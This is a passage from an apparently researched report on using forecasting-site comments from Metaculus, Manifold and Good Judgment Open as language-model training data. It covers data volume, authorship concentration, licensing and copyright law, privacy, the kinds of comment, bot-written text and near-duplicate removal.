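| 1 | 100 million | 0.0007% | 100 million |
| 4 | 400 million | 0.003% | 370 million |
| 10 | 1 billion | 0.007% | 780 million |
| 100 | 10 billion | 0.07% | 1.6 billion |

Ten passes provide most of the benefit of new text. A hundred passes take ten times as much computing as ten but are worth only about twice as much, and on this curve no amount of repetition is worth more than 16.4 passes of new text. These numbers are only a rough guide, because they come from repeating the whole training set, while a trainer here would be repeating one small source within a huge mixture.

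In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) repeated 0.1% of the training data 100 times, so that the copies made up a tenth of the training text. A model with 800 million parameters then did about as well as a model half its size. Forecasting comments would have to be repeated 15,000 times to make up a tenth of a 15-trillion-token run, so repeating them a hundred times is unlikely to damage the model as a whole. The greater danger is that the model memorizes particular comments, including any that give away the answer to a question.

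More recent work suggests that trainers can get somewhat more out of repeated text if they adjust the training settings. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens, about the size of the high estimate for all the forecasting comments. With ordinary settings, models trained on the text too many times got worse at predicting new text. The results improved when the researchers raised weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small, to about 30 times its usual strength. But these models were trained on nothing else, and a company is unlikely to change the settings of a very large training run for one small source.

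The comments could make up a larger share of the data late in training, when developers often switch to a smaller selection of high-quality text. If that stage used 100 billion tokens, one pass over the comments would be 0.1% of it, and ten passes would be 1%.

Questions with known outcomes are scarce too. The counted collections cover 1,130 questions (498 from the tournament, 441 from Good Judgment Open and 191 from Manifold), with hundreds of texts on each question. Metaculus appears to have many more questions but far fewer comments on each, so its small share of the text could provide most of the independent outcomes.

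### A few people write most of it

The 55,099 texts that Zong and colleagues kept came from 2,284 people. Eight percent of these people made more than 50 forecasts each, and the others averaged 10.3. So about 183 people, less than 1% of the 23,530 who had made predictions on those questions, wrote some 33,500 of the texts, or 61%. A few of them wrote more than 1,000 each.

The 61% is slightly too high as a share of everything on the site, because Zong and colleagues had removed people with fewer than five texts. But if the two Good Judgment Open collections match, those 183 people still wrote at least 46% of all justifications longer than 10 tokens.

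The tournament's text was probably less concentrated. Karvetski and colleagues' filtered sample has 3,533 forecaster entries, one for each season a person took part in. In 1,770 of these, the person wrote rationales of at least ten words on ten or more questions. The other half can have contributed at most nine texts each, so the more active half wrote at least 71% of the texts. On Manifold, Pei and colleagues divided 853 commenters into quarters by how often they had bet. The quarter who bet most wrote about 54% of the comments in that test sample, and the quarter who commented most presumably wrote a larger share.

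Text is spread much more evenly among writers when researchers ask everyone to write. In the 2025 study that Karvetski and colleagues used as their second dataset, 3,143 people wrote 61,796 rationales on 24 questions. Each person could write up to 20, and the average was 19.7. The study produced more rationales than remained in the filtered sample from four years of the tournament. A trainer who needs more writers might therefore do better to commission text than to search for old threads.

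Concentration helps in one way, because the most prolific writers are the most likely to have enough resolved questions to be judged by results, provided their texts are not mostly updates on the same few questions. But a model trained on the unfiltered threads would learn the habits of a couple of hundred people, including their favorite phrases and mistakes. Repeating the collection ten times would repeat those habits too. A trainer can limit this by capping the number of texts from each author. It also makes sense to hold out whole authors as well as whole questions for testing, because otherwise a model could appear to recognize good reasoning when it has only learned to recognize a familiar writer.

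## Who may copy the comments and train on them

Anyone can read most forecasting comments for free, but a company that wants to train a commercial model on them should plan to ask permission first. Manifold requires a data license for that use. Metaculus has banned scraping in the terms of at least one large tournament. Requests to use comments from Good Judgment Open should go to the company that runs it. Academic researchers have more freedom to use the comments, especially in Europe.

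If a Metaculus user writes a 200-word comment on why a ceasefire will not last, they own the copyright as soon as they write it, without having to register it. Posting the comment gives Metaculus a license to use the text in the ways described in its terms. Metaculus also sets terms for visitors, which can forbid copying even text that Metaculus doesn't own. Copyright and privacy law also apply, and sometimes they allow or forbid copying regardless of the terms.

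Anyone training a model on the comments has to deal with all of these layers. Metaculus can't pass on more rights than the user gave it, and a trainer who broke the site's terms to get a comment is still in breach even if the user gave permission.

Copyright protects the wording of a comment but not the facts in it. In the US, anyone may copy the bare record that a user gave 5% on a certain day and that the question resolved "no". Very short or routine texts, such as "affirming prior forecast", don't qualify for protection either. Short texts can qualify more easily in Europe, where the EU's Court of Justice held in 2009 that an 11-word extract might be protected if it showed its author's own creative choices. Copyright almost certainly covers the long comments, which make up much of the text.

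Some comments also contain text the commenter never owned. A newspaper paragraph pasted into a comment still belongs to the newspaper, whatever license the forecasting platform grants. Filtering out pasted articles is therefore useful for legal reasons too.

### Metaculus

Metaculus's *Official Competition Rules for the Bridgewater Open Forecasting Tournament* (2025), last changed on 5 December 2025, bar entrants in its early 2026 contest with Bridgewater from crawling or scraping any page, by hand or with a program. Entrants also may not copy or store "any significant portion" of the site's content, which includes other users' comments. These limits still apply where the site offers a download, so being able to get comments from the data files that Metaculus provides for each post does not give a trainer a license to use them.

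The terms also forbid using content without its owner's consent, and a comment's owner is normally its writer. Users keep ownership and give Metaculus a free, permanent and worldwide license. Most of the license lets Metaculus run the site by displaying the text, adapting it to different devices and passing it to other users. For public posts, the license is broader and covers use "in connection with the Services for any purpose".

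I lean slightly toward reading the license as too narrow to let Metaculus sell comments to an AI company. The terms introduce it as a way to display posts and let other users enjoy them, and a court might hold Metaculus to that. But the words "any purpose" support a broader reading, and the terms count Metaculus's products among its services. In either case, a buyer would want Metaculus to promise in the contract that it has the right to sell. Other users also get a license, but only "as permitted by the functionality of the Services", which seems to mean reading and replying rather than pretraining.

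Sponsors are better placed to obtain rights to the comments. In the Bridgewater contest, the sponsor receives the same scope of rights in competition entries as Metaculus. The general competition rules (Metaculus, 2025), last changed in June 2025, count as an entry any user content that Metaculus considers to pertain to a competition. They let Metaculus transfer or sublicense its rights to sponsors and other partners, as far as the site-wide Terms of Use permit. A lab could therefore sponsor a tournament on subjects it cares about and negotiate for the comments in advance. It would get new text from people who had all accepted the same terms, so its rights would be clearer than for text assembled from old threads.

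Those general rules contain no crawling ban of their own but refer to the site-wide Terms of Use. The Bridgewater terms override the site-wide ones where they conflict, so two comments posted on the same day can fall under different rules, depending on whether they belong to a tournament. The Bridgewater contest required participants to be at least 18, while Metaculus generally admits people from 13, so an unfiltered collection probably includes comments by minors. A trainer should save dated copies of the site-wide terms and any tournament rules with the comments.

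Only Metaculus can enforce the Bridgewater terms against a scraper, because the terms give no rights to third parties. An author who objects to the copying would have to rely on copyright or privacy law.

Metaculus's open-source license covers the site's code but not what users write there. The rewritten code is available under the BSD 2-Clause license, which lets people use, change and redistribute it if they keep the copyright notice. According to Metaculus, a dozen organizations have copied the code, and some have asked about running their own sites on it. Manifold's code is also open source, and its license doesn't cover what users write either.

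### Manifold

Manifold used to be the easiest of the three. At the time of an August 2023 data release, it invited people in its documentation to use the API "for any purpose you'd like", and that invitation was still there after it updated its data files in July 2024. Anyone training a model then faced few restrictions beyond a limit of 1,000 requests a minute.

By February 2026 Manifold had removed the invitation. It now forbids anyone to train AI models on API data for commercial purposes without a data license. It allows academic research, personal projects and non-commercial use, and it bans scraping the site except through the API. The documentation gives an email address for commercial licensing but no price. A third-party copy of the documentation on skills.cat, saved in July 2026, has the same rule.

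The change came between July 2024 and February 2026, probably around the end of January 2026, when Manifold (2026) updated its privacy policy. Under that policy, Manifold may license or sell users' public comments, trades and usernames to third parties as part of data products or research datasets. This fits the company's turn toward business customers the year before. Manifold also promises not to use personal information to train general-purpose AI models for sale, but a company that buys the comments could train such a model itself.

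A commercial trainer lacks the license to the comments, but technical limits are not much of an obstacle to collecting them. The current limit is 500 requests a minute, so even if each of the estimated 500,000 comments needed its own request, a program could collect them all in about 17 hours.

Someone who collected comments in 2023, when Manifold allowed any purpose, is in a stronger position than someone who starts today, but it is hard to tell how much stronger. Manifold gave that permission as an informal invitation on a documentation page, which a company can usually withdraw, and training a model in 2026 would be a new use of the old copies. Manifold also could only permit what its users had allowed it to. The bulk files from those years contained markets and trades but no comments.

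The word "commercial" is also ambiguous. Suppose a university group trains a small model on Manifold comments and publishes it for anyone to download, and a company then builds a product on that model. The group's work looks like academic research, and the company never used the API. Manifold might still object, particularly if the company had paid for the research. A group that plans to release a model would be safer asking Manifold first.

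### Good Judgment Open and the intelligence tournament

The party to ask about training on comments from Good Judgment Open is almost certainly the site's operator, Good Judgment Inc, rather than Cultivate Labs, which supplies the software. Cultivate Labs' *Subscription Agreement* (2024), a template for its customers, gives the software company no rights in a customer's data. The company may not disclose that data unless the customer agrees in writing or the law requires it, and the customer is responsible for having collected it legally. If Good Judgment Inc's contract resembles this template, Cultivate Labs has no rights in the comments that it could license.

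Good Judgment Inc can give permission on behalf of the site, but whether that covers the comments depends on what its forecasters agreed to when they signed up. Permission may also be needed from outside clients that set questions, since they may have negotiated their own rights in the answers. *The Economist*, for instance, asked the question about Kim Jong Un's visit to Seoul.

Academic groups, including Zong et al. and Kotamraju and Blanco, have worked with the site's text for years. Researchers can therefore get the text and publish findings about it, but that doesn't mean a company could train a commercial model on the same files, as people sometimes assume. Good Judgment Inc's small public sample is safer to start with, though it is only enough for testing code.

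The tournament is a separate case because its forecasters were taking part in university research funded by the US government. The funding doesn't put their writing in the public domain, because that rule covers works by federal employees and the forecasters were volunteers. The Good Judgment Project placed forecasts and questions from the tournament in Harvard's Dataverse, an archive where each dataset has its own terms. Anyone training a model on the rationales should check that the terms cover them, since permission to reuse the probabilities may not extend to the text written beside them. The consent forms matter too. People who agreed in 2012 to a study of forecasting were not thinking of language models, and a university ethics board might ask whether training is consistent with what they were told.

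### What crawlers can reach

Many websites have a robots.txt file that lists the parts of the site that automated programs called crawlers should not visit. The file can set separate rules for named crawlers, so a site can allow search engине crawlers but exclude those that collect AI training data. Compliance is voluntary, and the file often conflicts with the site's terms. In C4, a cleaned web collection that many developers have used for pretraining, 45% of the text comes from sites whose terms restrict crawling. A developer who checks only robots.txt will miss many of those restrictions.

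C4 and many other open collections start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages. Its crawler obeys robots.txt and does not run the scripts on a page. Modern sites often use scripts to load comments, so an archived copy may contain the question and the number of comments but not the comments themselves. Nobody seems to have published a count of forecasting comments in Common Crawl. A trainer could make one with fairly little work by looking up the three web addresses in its public index, downloading a few hundred of the archived pages and searching them for comments known to be on the live site.

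C4 contains no Manifold comments, because it comes from a crawl made in April 2019 and Manifold's records begin in December 2021. It could contain comments from the other two sites.

Metaculus requires programs to log in before they can read comments through its API, according to skills.sh, a third-party guide. The login's importance is mainly legal, because people who create an account normally click to accept the terms and so have a contract with the site. Visitors who only load a public page may never have seen the terms, and US courts are often reluctant to hold them to those terms. Manifold's API provides market data without a login, so its position against an anonymous collector is somewhat weaker, although Manifold states that its terms apply to all use of the API.

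### Datasets with a license that nobody could give

Forecasting questions circulate in public datasets, some still with the original site's formatting and help links. If a student scrapes 20,000 questions and the comments on them, then uploads everything under an open license that allows commercial use, the license covers only what the student made, such as the code and any labels. It doesn't give anyone rights to the comments, because the student doesn't hold those rights.

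A company that downloads the file has not accepted the platform's terms, so the platform would struggle to sue it for breach of contract. This does not affect the commenters' copyright. In the US, an honest mistake about who owned a text can reduce the damages, but it is not a defense to infringement.

Labels of this kind are often unreliable. *70% of AI Training Datasets Have the Wrong License* summarizes audits of popular hosting sites in which more than 70% of datasets had no license information and the error rate was above 50%. The title overstates the first finding by counting missing licenses as wrong ones. In a later audit of nearly 4,000 datasets, fewer than a third had restrictive labels, although more than 80% of the source content in widely used text, speech and video datasets carried non-commercial restrictions. Labels on forecasting datasets may be more or less reliable than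 this. For Manifold comments, the date of collection would be a useful first check, since an open label from 2023 may reflect what Manifold allowed then.

### Fair use in the United States

US law allows some copying without permission as *fair use*. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it was copied and the effect on its market. Trial judges applied this test to AI training in three 2025 rulings, which are not fully consistent.

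In February, a court in Delaware ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' summaries of legal cases to build a competing search tool that wasn't generative AI. In June, Judge William Alsup in San Francisco ruled that Anthropic's training of language models on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims. Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in a similar case. He stressed that the authors suing Meta had brought too little evidence of harm to their market, but thought that training without permission would often be illegal. None of these rulings binds other courts, and appeals courts may decide differently.

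The case for treating training on forecasting comments as fair use looks fairly good. The comments are factual, their authors published them without charge, and a model that learns from them doesn't stop anyone from reading the thread. A company that planned to sell forecasts in competition with the platform it copied from would have reason to worry about the Delaware ruling. The piracy half of the Anthropic ruling also shows that how a company obtained its copies can count against it even when the training itself is lawful.

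Manifold's data license complicates the question of market harm, because copying without paying could damage a market for training data if one exists. The Delaware court accepted this kind of harm, and both San Francisco judges rejected it. The US Copyright Office took a middle position in a May 2025 draft report, which counts lost license fees against fair use where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop. Even then, Manifold collects the license fee while the commenters own the copyright, so it isn't obvious that the commenters have lost anything.

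Training on the same comments many times could weaken the fair use defense, since it makes a model more likely to memorize them. The authors who sued Anthropic did not allege that the model had given users copies of their books, but commenters who found their own words in a model's answers could make that complaint.

Few commenters are likely to sue. American authors must register a work with the Copyright Office before they can bring a case, and damages set by statute (up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement) are generally available only if they registered before the copying began. Hardly anyone registers a forum comment. Without early registration, an author would have to prove an actual loss, which is probably close to nothing for a one-paragraph comment.

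The platforms are the more likely opponents, and they would rely on their terms of service. Fair use is a defense to copyright claims, but it does not automatically excuse breaking a contract. In 2022, for example, an appeals court found that the company hiQ probably did not violate the federal computer crime law by scraping public LinkedIn profiles, but later that year a trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

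But a platform that doesn't own its users' posts may be unable to use its terms to stop others from copying them. In 2024 Judge Alsup dismissed a suit by X, formerly Twitter, against the scraping company Bright Data. X's users keep their copyright, and Alsup reasoned that X could not use its terms to create a private copyright system over other people's posts. Other courts have enforced contracts that restrict copying, so the law is far from settled. Alsup's ruling matters for Metaculus because its Bridgewater terms also leave ownership with users and send all disputes to the courts of San Francisco, where Alsup ruled.

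### The European opt-out

EU copyright law has two exceptions for *text and data mining*, which means analyzing large amounts of text with software. One lets research organizations and cultural institutions, such as universities and libraries, copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and a contract cannot take this right away. A university in the EU that can lawfully read a thread can therefore mine it for research even if the site's terms forbid it, although the platform may take measures to protect its servers.

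The other exception is open to anyone, including companies, unless the rights holder has opted out appropriately. For text on the public web, the opt-out must be machine-readable. The European Commission, national regulators and most lawyers treat AI training as a form of text and data mining, though the courts are still working out the limits.

A comment's author holds the rights to it but can't edit the site's robots.txt, and it is unclear whether the platform can opt out of automated copying on the author's behalf. A similar German case concerned a photograph on a picture agency's website. In 2024 a Hamburg court thought the agency's plain-English ban on automated copying probably counted as an opt-out. The appeals court disagreed in December 2025, at least for copying done in 2021, because software of that time could not reliably have interpreted the ban. Today's language models can interpret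 terms of service without difficulty, so a company that trains one may find it hard to argue that its software couldn't process Manifold's.

Memorized text can also infringe copyright in Europe. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, because users could retrieve the lyrics with simple prompts, and that the text and data mining exception did not cover those copies. The same reasoning could apply to comments repeated a hundred times in training, since a model might memorize them.

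Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has also required companies that put new general-purpose models on the European market to have a policy for respecting opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training data. Under the official template, larger companies list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. Forecasting sites might well appear there. C4 has around 156 billion tokens from some 15 million sites, which averages roughly 10,000 tokens a site. A crawler that collected all of the estimated 7 million tokens of Metaculus comments would have about 700 times that average from one site. Commenters could learn from such a listing that a company had crawled the site, but not which comments it had kept.

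The United Kingdom is stricter with companies. Its exception for text and data analysis covers non-commercial research only, and contracts can't override it.

### Comments as personal data

A comment under a username is usually personal data in Europe, even if the name is invented, because the username links everything one person has written. Metaculus's May 2024 privacy policy lists public comments among the information the company collects. Its *EEA and UK Privacy Addendum* justifies much of the company's own processing by "legitimate interests", a legal ground that requires weighing the company's purpose against the user's rights. The listed interests include facilitating research and running the site, but not training other companies' models, so an outside trainer would need its own justification.

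European data protection authorities agreed in December 2024 that legitimate interests can justify AI training in some cases. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, after Meta had told users and let them object. A developer training on forecasting comments could also tell the commenters and let them object. Because so few people wrote most of the text, the developer would find it harder than usual to argue that telling them takes too much effort.

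A few people write many of the comments, so a single objection can noticeably shrink a dataset. If one of the most prolific writers on Good Judgment Open asked a trainer to erase their work, a collection like the one Zong and colleagues used would lose about 2% of its texts. A trainer can easily remove someone's comments from a dataset if the records keep an author code, but removing their influence from a model that has already learned from them is hard, so trainers should handle objections before training starts.

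Replacing usernames with random codes is sensible but doesn't make the comments anonymous, because anyone who pastes a sentence into a search engine may find the original thread. Comments about elections can also reveal political opinions, which European law protects more strictly than most other personal data, though less so where people have clearly made those opinions public themselves.

Track records may be more sensitive than the comments. Bridgewater used its contest to look for people to hire, and entrants agreed that Metaculus could pass on their names and results. A dataset that ranks identifiable forecasters by accuracy could also affect their job prospects, but they have not agreed to that use. A trainer needs the scores to choose good comments, but a published dataset can omit the scores or give them only in broad bands.

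American privacy law gives commenters less protection. California's law largely exempts information that people have made public themselves. Manifold tells Californians that its licensed data products may include their public comments because of this exemption and because they have granted it distribution rights. When users delete their accounts, Manifold says it will erase or anonymize most of their personal data, typically within 30 to 90 days, but copies that customers have already bought are harder to recall.

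### Asking the authors

Users keep their copyright, at least under the Metaculus terms discussed above, and the platform's license doesn't stop them from licensing the same text to someone else. Someone training a model can therefore also ask commenters directly for permission. Because so few people write most of the text, a few dozen agreements could cover a useful share of it.

Forecasters may be able to request their comments from the platform instead of copying them by hand. Metaculus tells users in Europe and the UK that they can request their data in a common format such as a spreadsheet file, and Manifold lets users ask for a copy of theirs. A forecaster could then pass on their own comments, and no one would have to scrape the site. The trainer would still have to remove pasted articles and other people's words, and replies would lose some of their context. Prolific forecasters might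 want to be paid. A trainer could also ask them which of their old arguments they still think were good.

The table shows where each source stood in late 2026.

| Source | Permitted use | Open point |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Reading and ordinary use of the site; the Bridgewater terms ban scraping and large-scale copying | Whether users' license to Metaculus lets it sell comments for training, and what the site-wide terms add outside tournaments |
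| Manifold | Academic, personal and non-commercial training through the API; commercial training only with a data license | The price, and how to treat comments collected while any use was allowed |
| Good Judgment Open | Academic groups have analyzed the text; commercial training needs an agreement with Good Judgment Inc | What forecasters agreed to, and whether clients who set questions have rights in the answers |
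| Intelligence tournament | Research under the terms attached to each archived dataset | Whether those terms and the original consent cover the written rationales |

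## How the comments read and what they are about

Many forecasting comments make little sense without the page they came from. One comment on Good Judgment Open reads, in full, "Returning to initial forecast", which is clear only to someone who can see the commenter's earlier forecasts. Other comments depend on a news story, the crowd forecast or the question's detailed rules. A model trained on the comments alone could pick up the tone of forecasting without learning how forecasters arrive at their numbers. A trainer therefore has to decide what context to include with each kind of comment.

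### Kinds of comment

The one-line update is probably the most common kind of comment. In the intelligence tournament, ten stock phrases account for about two in five rationales. A model trained on these lines alone learns only to write the phrases. To learn more, it needs the author's earlier forecasts with their dates, and ideally the news that came out in between. With that context, even "affirming prior forecast" has some value, because it records that someone looked at the question again and saw no reason to change the forecast.

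Some commenters cite the crowd forecast to support their own. In early 2021, Good Judgment Open asked whether Italy would have a new prime minister before September. Kotamraju and Blanco quote a forecaster who entered 100%, mentioned media talk about candidates and added that "the Crowd is 98% Yes". A model needs the crowd forecast from that moment to follow this reasoning, and even then it mostly learns to copy the crowd. Copying can work well on a forecasting site, but it doesn't help a model answer a question nobody else has forecast.

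Kotamraju and Blanco read 400 justifications by hand, half from correct predictions and half from wrong ones. About 24% referred to an earlier forecast, whether the commenter's own, another user's or the crowd's. All 400 came from days when their best program for combining forecasts got the answer wrong, so the share in ordinary threads may be lower.

Another forecaster on the Italian question entered 99% and explained that a substantial majority now backed Mario Draghi, who also seemed to be the European Union's favorite. The comment links to the parliamentary numbers and thanks a fellow user for finding them. This is a much better argument, but the numbers are on other pages. A trainer who wants to include the evidence in the training text would have to fetch the linked pages as they stood in February 2021, and some will have changed or disappeared.

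Other users paste in the news instead of linking to it. Zong and colleagues removed 3,873 forecasts because more than half of their text was inside quotation marks, often from sources such as Wikipedia or *The New York Times*. That is about 4% of all justifications if their collection matches Kotamraju and Blanco's. The true share of copied text is higher, since the rule misses text pasted without quotation marks and quotations that make up half of a comment or less.

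When a comment quotes an article, that article is probably already elsewhere in the model's pretraining data. The new part is the commenter's own sentence about why the article matters, so a trainer should mark where the quotation ends and record its source and date. Deleting the quotation can leave the "this" in a comment like "this settles it" with nothing to refer to. Replacing the quotation with a one-line summary in brackets would solve that.

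Comments that open with a base rate are the easiest to learn from because they include their main evidence. One forecaster, for example, pointed out that no North Korean leader had visited Seoul since the partition of Korea. A model needs only the question and the date to follow that argument. The history in these comments could be wrong, and their confident tone makes errors easy to miss, so it is worth checking a sample against a reference source.

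Disputes over resolution criteria take the most context to understand. One question asked whether Iran would host a leader from one of the G7 countries on an official visit before July 2016. A forecaster wrote, "I guess Greek head of state does not count, but we are getting close". Kotamraju and Blanco give this as an example of a comment without a logical argument, which seems a little harsh. The first half reads the rules correctly, since Greece isn't in the G7. The second half suggests that a visit from one European leader makes another more likely, and Italy's prime minister did go to Tehran in April 2016. To work this out, a model would need the full criteria, a list of G7 members, and any clarifications the site had published by then.

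Other comments give only a verdict. Before Google's AlphaGo program played the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, one user wrote "Software isn't good enough yet". AlphaGo won four of the five games. Another comment called its question "pretty much decided, unless something completely out of the blue happens", which would fit under almost any question on the site. About 15% of the 400 justifications relied on generic arguments like this one, and 55% had no logical argument. Adding the question to the training text shows a model what the verdict was about, but not the reasons for it.

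Jokes, such as the "Toyota Camry" answer, seem most common on Manifold. Someone who bets on an absurd answer for fun hasn't expressed a belief, so a trainer could use a language model to flag likely jokes, then keep their text but drop the probabilities.

### How often people use base rates

Karvetski and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to look for sixty reasoning patterns in their filtered sample of tournament data. It found causal reasoning in 77% of the sample and statistical reasoning in 19%. So although using base rates is the best-known advice in forecasting, the data doesn't suggest that the threads are full of formulaic openings such as "this has happened in three of the past twenty years, so the chance is 15%." If they were, a model would soon learn all they could teach.

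The 19% for statistical reasoning covers any forecast that reasons from past events or data, including simple statistics and models, so base rates must be rarer than that. Causal reasoning means naming something that will drive the outcome and using it in the forecast. The comment on the six-party talks, which relied on what Washington and Kim wanted, is a typical example.

The order of the two patterns is more reliable than their exact percentages. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the same rationales, and its scores for statistical reasoning had a correlation above 0.7 with GPT-4o's. But the results also depend on how researchers set up the task. When GPT-4o scored 500 rationales on one pattern at a time instead of all sixty together, only about 60% of the scores stayed the same. Any trace of a pattern also counts toward its percentage, so the 77% includes rationales with only part of a causal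 argument.

The 77% figure for causal reasoning also seems to clash with Kotamraju and Blanco's finding that 45% of comments on Good Judgment Open had a logical argument. Much of the gap comes from the shortest comments. Karvetski and colleagues excluded comments under ten words, but about a quarter of the justifications on Good Judgment Open are around that length or shorter. If none of those contain causal reasoning and 77% of the others do, the overall share is about 58%. Kotamraju and Blanco's readers also judged comments from harder days and probably used a stricter standard. With the same adjustment for short comments, statistical reasoning would appear in about 14% of all comments.

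So there is plenty of boilerplate, but it consists of short updates rather than base rates.

Nobody seems to have published the same count for Metaculus, so whether it differs is unknown. Its comments may contain more statistics, because about 15% of the resolved Metaculus questions in one large collection ask for a quantity, and the natural way to forecast a quantity such as next month's jobless claims is to look at the previous months. They may also contain fewer, because some tournament forecasters had taken a course that told them to use base rates, and most users of a public website have not. Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 newcomers randomly assigned to this training with 199 who got none, and the trained group used more statistical reasoning even after the researchers allowed for the length of their rationales.

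The date of a comment could also matter. The tournament ended in 2015, the year Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* brought its methods to a wide audience, so later commenters may have read the advice without taking the course. Karvetski and colleagues also scored rationales from 2025, but they published only how the scores related to accuracy, not how common each pattern was.

A trainer could measure how common these patterns are on Metaculus by scoring a random sample of comments. Scoring a rationale on all sixty patterns costs about two cents with a leading model from spring 2026, so scoring 2,000 comments would cost less than $40. If 19% of all comments used statistical reasoning, the estimate from that sample would normally be within two percentage points. Splitting the sample by year would show changes over time, though less precisely.

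In fewer than 1% of the tournament rationales, the forecaster made a Fermi estimate, which involves breaking a problem into smaller parts and estimating each one. Forecasters judged how reliable a source was in fewer than 1%, and disagreed with a teammate in fewer than 1%. A model trained on these texts could learn that forecasters trust their sources without checking them and never disagree with each other. However, the sample holds only the first rationale each person wrote on a question, and people are more likely to argue in replies, which is another reason to keep the replies.

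### Comments written by bots

AI programs may already have written more forecasting text than people have. Metaculus' *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting* describes a $50,000 bot tournament that runs three times a year, with 300 to 500 questions per round. Most of the questions come from the site's regular feed, so Metaculus can compare the bots with its human crowd. A smaller contest, MiniBench, has about 60 questions every two weeks, or some 1,500 a year. Software creates and resolves these questions from public data.

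If each of the 274 bots in the summer 2026 round answered 400 questions and wrote 400 tokens per question, they would produce 44 million tokens in one season, about six times the estimated total for all human comments on Metaculus. Many bots skip questions, but they would still exceed the human total if they answered only a quarter of the questions.

How much of this text reaches the public threads depends on the rules and the software. According to the announcement, bot makers must complete a survey about their models and methods to stay eligible for prizes. The announcement includes no requirement to publish the reasoning behind each forecast, though the detailed rules may. Some bots may post their reasoning as private comments, which a public download would leave out but a dataset from Metaculus itself might include.

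Bot comments also resemble one another closely. Metaculus gives newcomers a template bot that they can set up in 30 minutes, along with free credits to run it, so many entrants start from the same code. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, print a lightly modified version of the Metaculus prompt. It casts the model as a professional forecaster at a job interview. The model then has to write down:

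- how much time is left before the outcome is known
- what happens if nothing changes
- a scenario in which the answer is "no"
- a scenario in which the answer is "yes"
- its reasoning, with extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly
- a probability between 0 and 100

This is sensible advice, and people follow it too. But in a thread where fifty bots use it, a model would be trained on the same outline fifty times with nearly the same facts. It might learn that a forecast always consists of one "yes" story and one "no" story, and write both even when they don't affect the number. It would also give the status quo extra weight out of habit, without checking whether the situation is stable.

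Bots that run on the same model add especially little information. Schneider and Schramm had groups of three models forecast 202 questions from a Metaculus bot tournament, read one another's reasoning and then forecast again. Groups of three different models improved by about 4% when all three had started with the same background information. Groups of three copies of the same model did not improve, and if anything got slightly worse. The experiment tested reading rationales before forecasting, not training on them, but it suggests that ten comments from one model contain much less than ten times the information in a single comment.

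In the same study, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro condense the public commentary on each question into three blocks of information. For a question on US jobless claims in June 2025, the blocks listed recent claims, announced job cuts and the states with the largest increases. Giving the models these summaries did not measurably improve their forecasts. The summaries may have left out something important, and many of the comments may have come from other bots that had read the same news. Either way, the result is weak support for using such threads as a source of facts.

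The bot template puts the probability last, so a model learning to predict the next word processes the reasoning before the number. This order is worth copying in records of human comments, because training on it can encourage the model to use the argument when predicting the number.

### Removing templates and near-copies

Exact copies are easy to find with a program that converts each comment to lower case, strips the punctuation and replaces every number with the same symbol, so that "Affirming at 12%" and "affirming at 15" become identical. Sorting the results by frequency would bring the stock phrases to the top within minutes.

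Near-copies take more work. The usual method breaks each text into overlapping runs of words and measures how many runs two texts share:

$$J = \frac{\text{runs that appear in both texts}}{\text{runs that appear in at least one of them}}$$

Two identical texts score 1, and two with nothing in common score 0. A million comments form about 500 billion pairs, so programs first compute a short fingerprint of each text and compare only texts whose fingerprints partly match. This shortcut is called MinHash.

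Trainers who clean web pages often treat two texts as copies if their similarity score is above roughly 0.8. That threshold is too strict for forecasting comments. If two 20-word comments differ in one word near the middle, each contains 16 runs of five words, and the changed word affects five of them. The comments therefore share 11 of 21 distinct runs and score 0.52. With runs of three words, they score 0.71. Two 200-word comments that differ in one word would score 0.95 even with runs of five. A trainer should therefore use shorter runs and a lower threshold for short comments, and check some of the matches by hand, because a single different word, such as "not", can reverse a comment's meaning.

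This method misses bot templates because the facts change from question to question while the outline stays the same. It works better to look for the outline, which covers the time left, the status quo, a "no" scenario and a "yes" scenario, in that order. Metaculus labels declared bots, which provides thousands of confirmed examples for training a detector. Comments from before ChatGPT came out in late 2022 provide the human examples, since hardly anyone was pasting in chatbot text then.

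Testing the detector on some held-out older comments also shows how many human comments it would wrongly remove. This is a real risk because the bot prompt follows advice that good human forecasters already used, so people who write careful, well-organized rationales are the most likely to be mistaken for bots. If the detector flagged 5% of the older comments, a trainer would want to read some of the flagged ones before deleting anything.

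Removing stock phrases can also distort the data. Forecasters chose "affirming prior forecast" so often because they had looked again and changed nothing. Without those entries, people would seem to revise their forecasts almost every time they return to a question, and a model could learn to overreact to news. One solution is to keep the forecast and its date and delete only the text. Another is to keep a few hundred examples of each phrase.

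Some questions are also near-copies of each other. A site may ask every week whether jobless claims will exceed some threshold, and the comments repeat last week's argument with new figures. A few dozen weeks of these threads are enough to teach a model the pattern. The threads should all go in the training data or all in the test data, because a model trained on one week's thread would score misleadingly well on the next week's.

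### Subjects

Politics is the main subject on both large forecasting sites. Kotamraju and Blanco analyzed 441 questions from Good Judgment Open with a program that groups words that tend to occur together. They found three main topics: elections, government actions such as negotiations and new laws, and wars and other violence. The justifications cover similar subjects, with about 71% containing a noun for an act, such as "election" or "deal", and 57% containing one for communication, such as "news".

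Metaculus's resolved questions only partly match its reputation for science, technology and AI. *Introducing FORECAST* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) uses 2,256 Metaculus questions that had a clear resolution and at least 100 forecasts. The table shows how many had each label, and a question can have several.

| Label | Questions | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 571 | 25% |
| Geopolitics | 486 | 22% |
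| Economy and business | 476 | 21% |
| Health and pandemics | 313 | 14% |
| Technology | 253 | 11% |
| Elections | 218 | 10% |
| Computing and mathematics | 192 | 9% |
| Artificial intelligence | 151 | 7% |
| Natural sciences | 139 | 6% |
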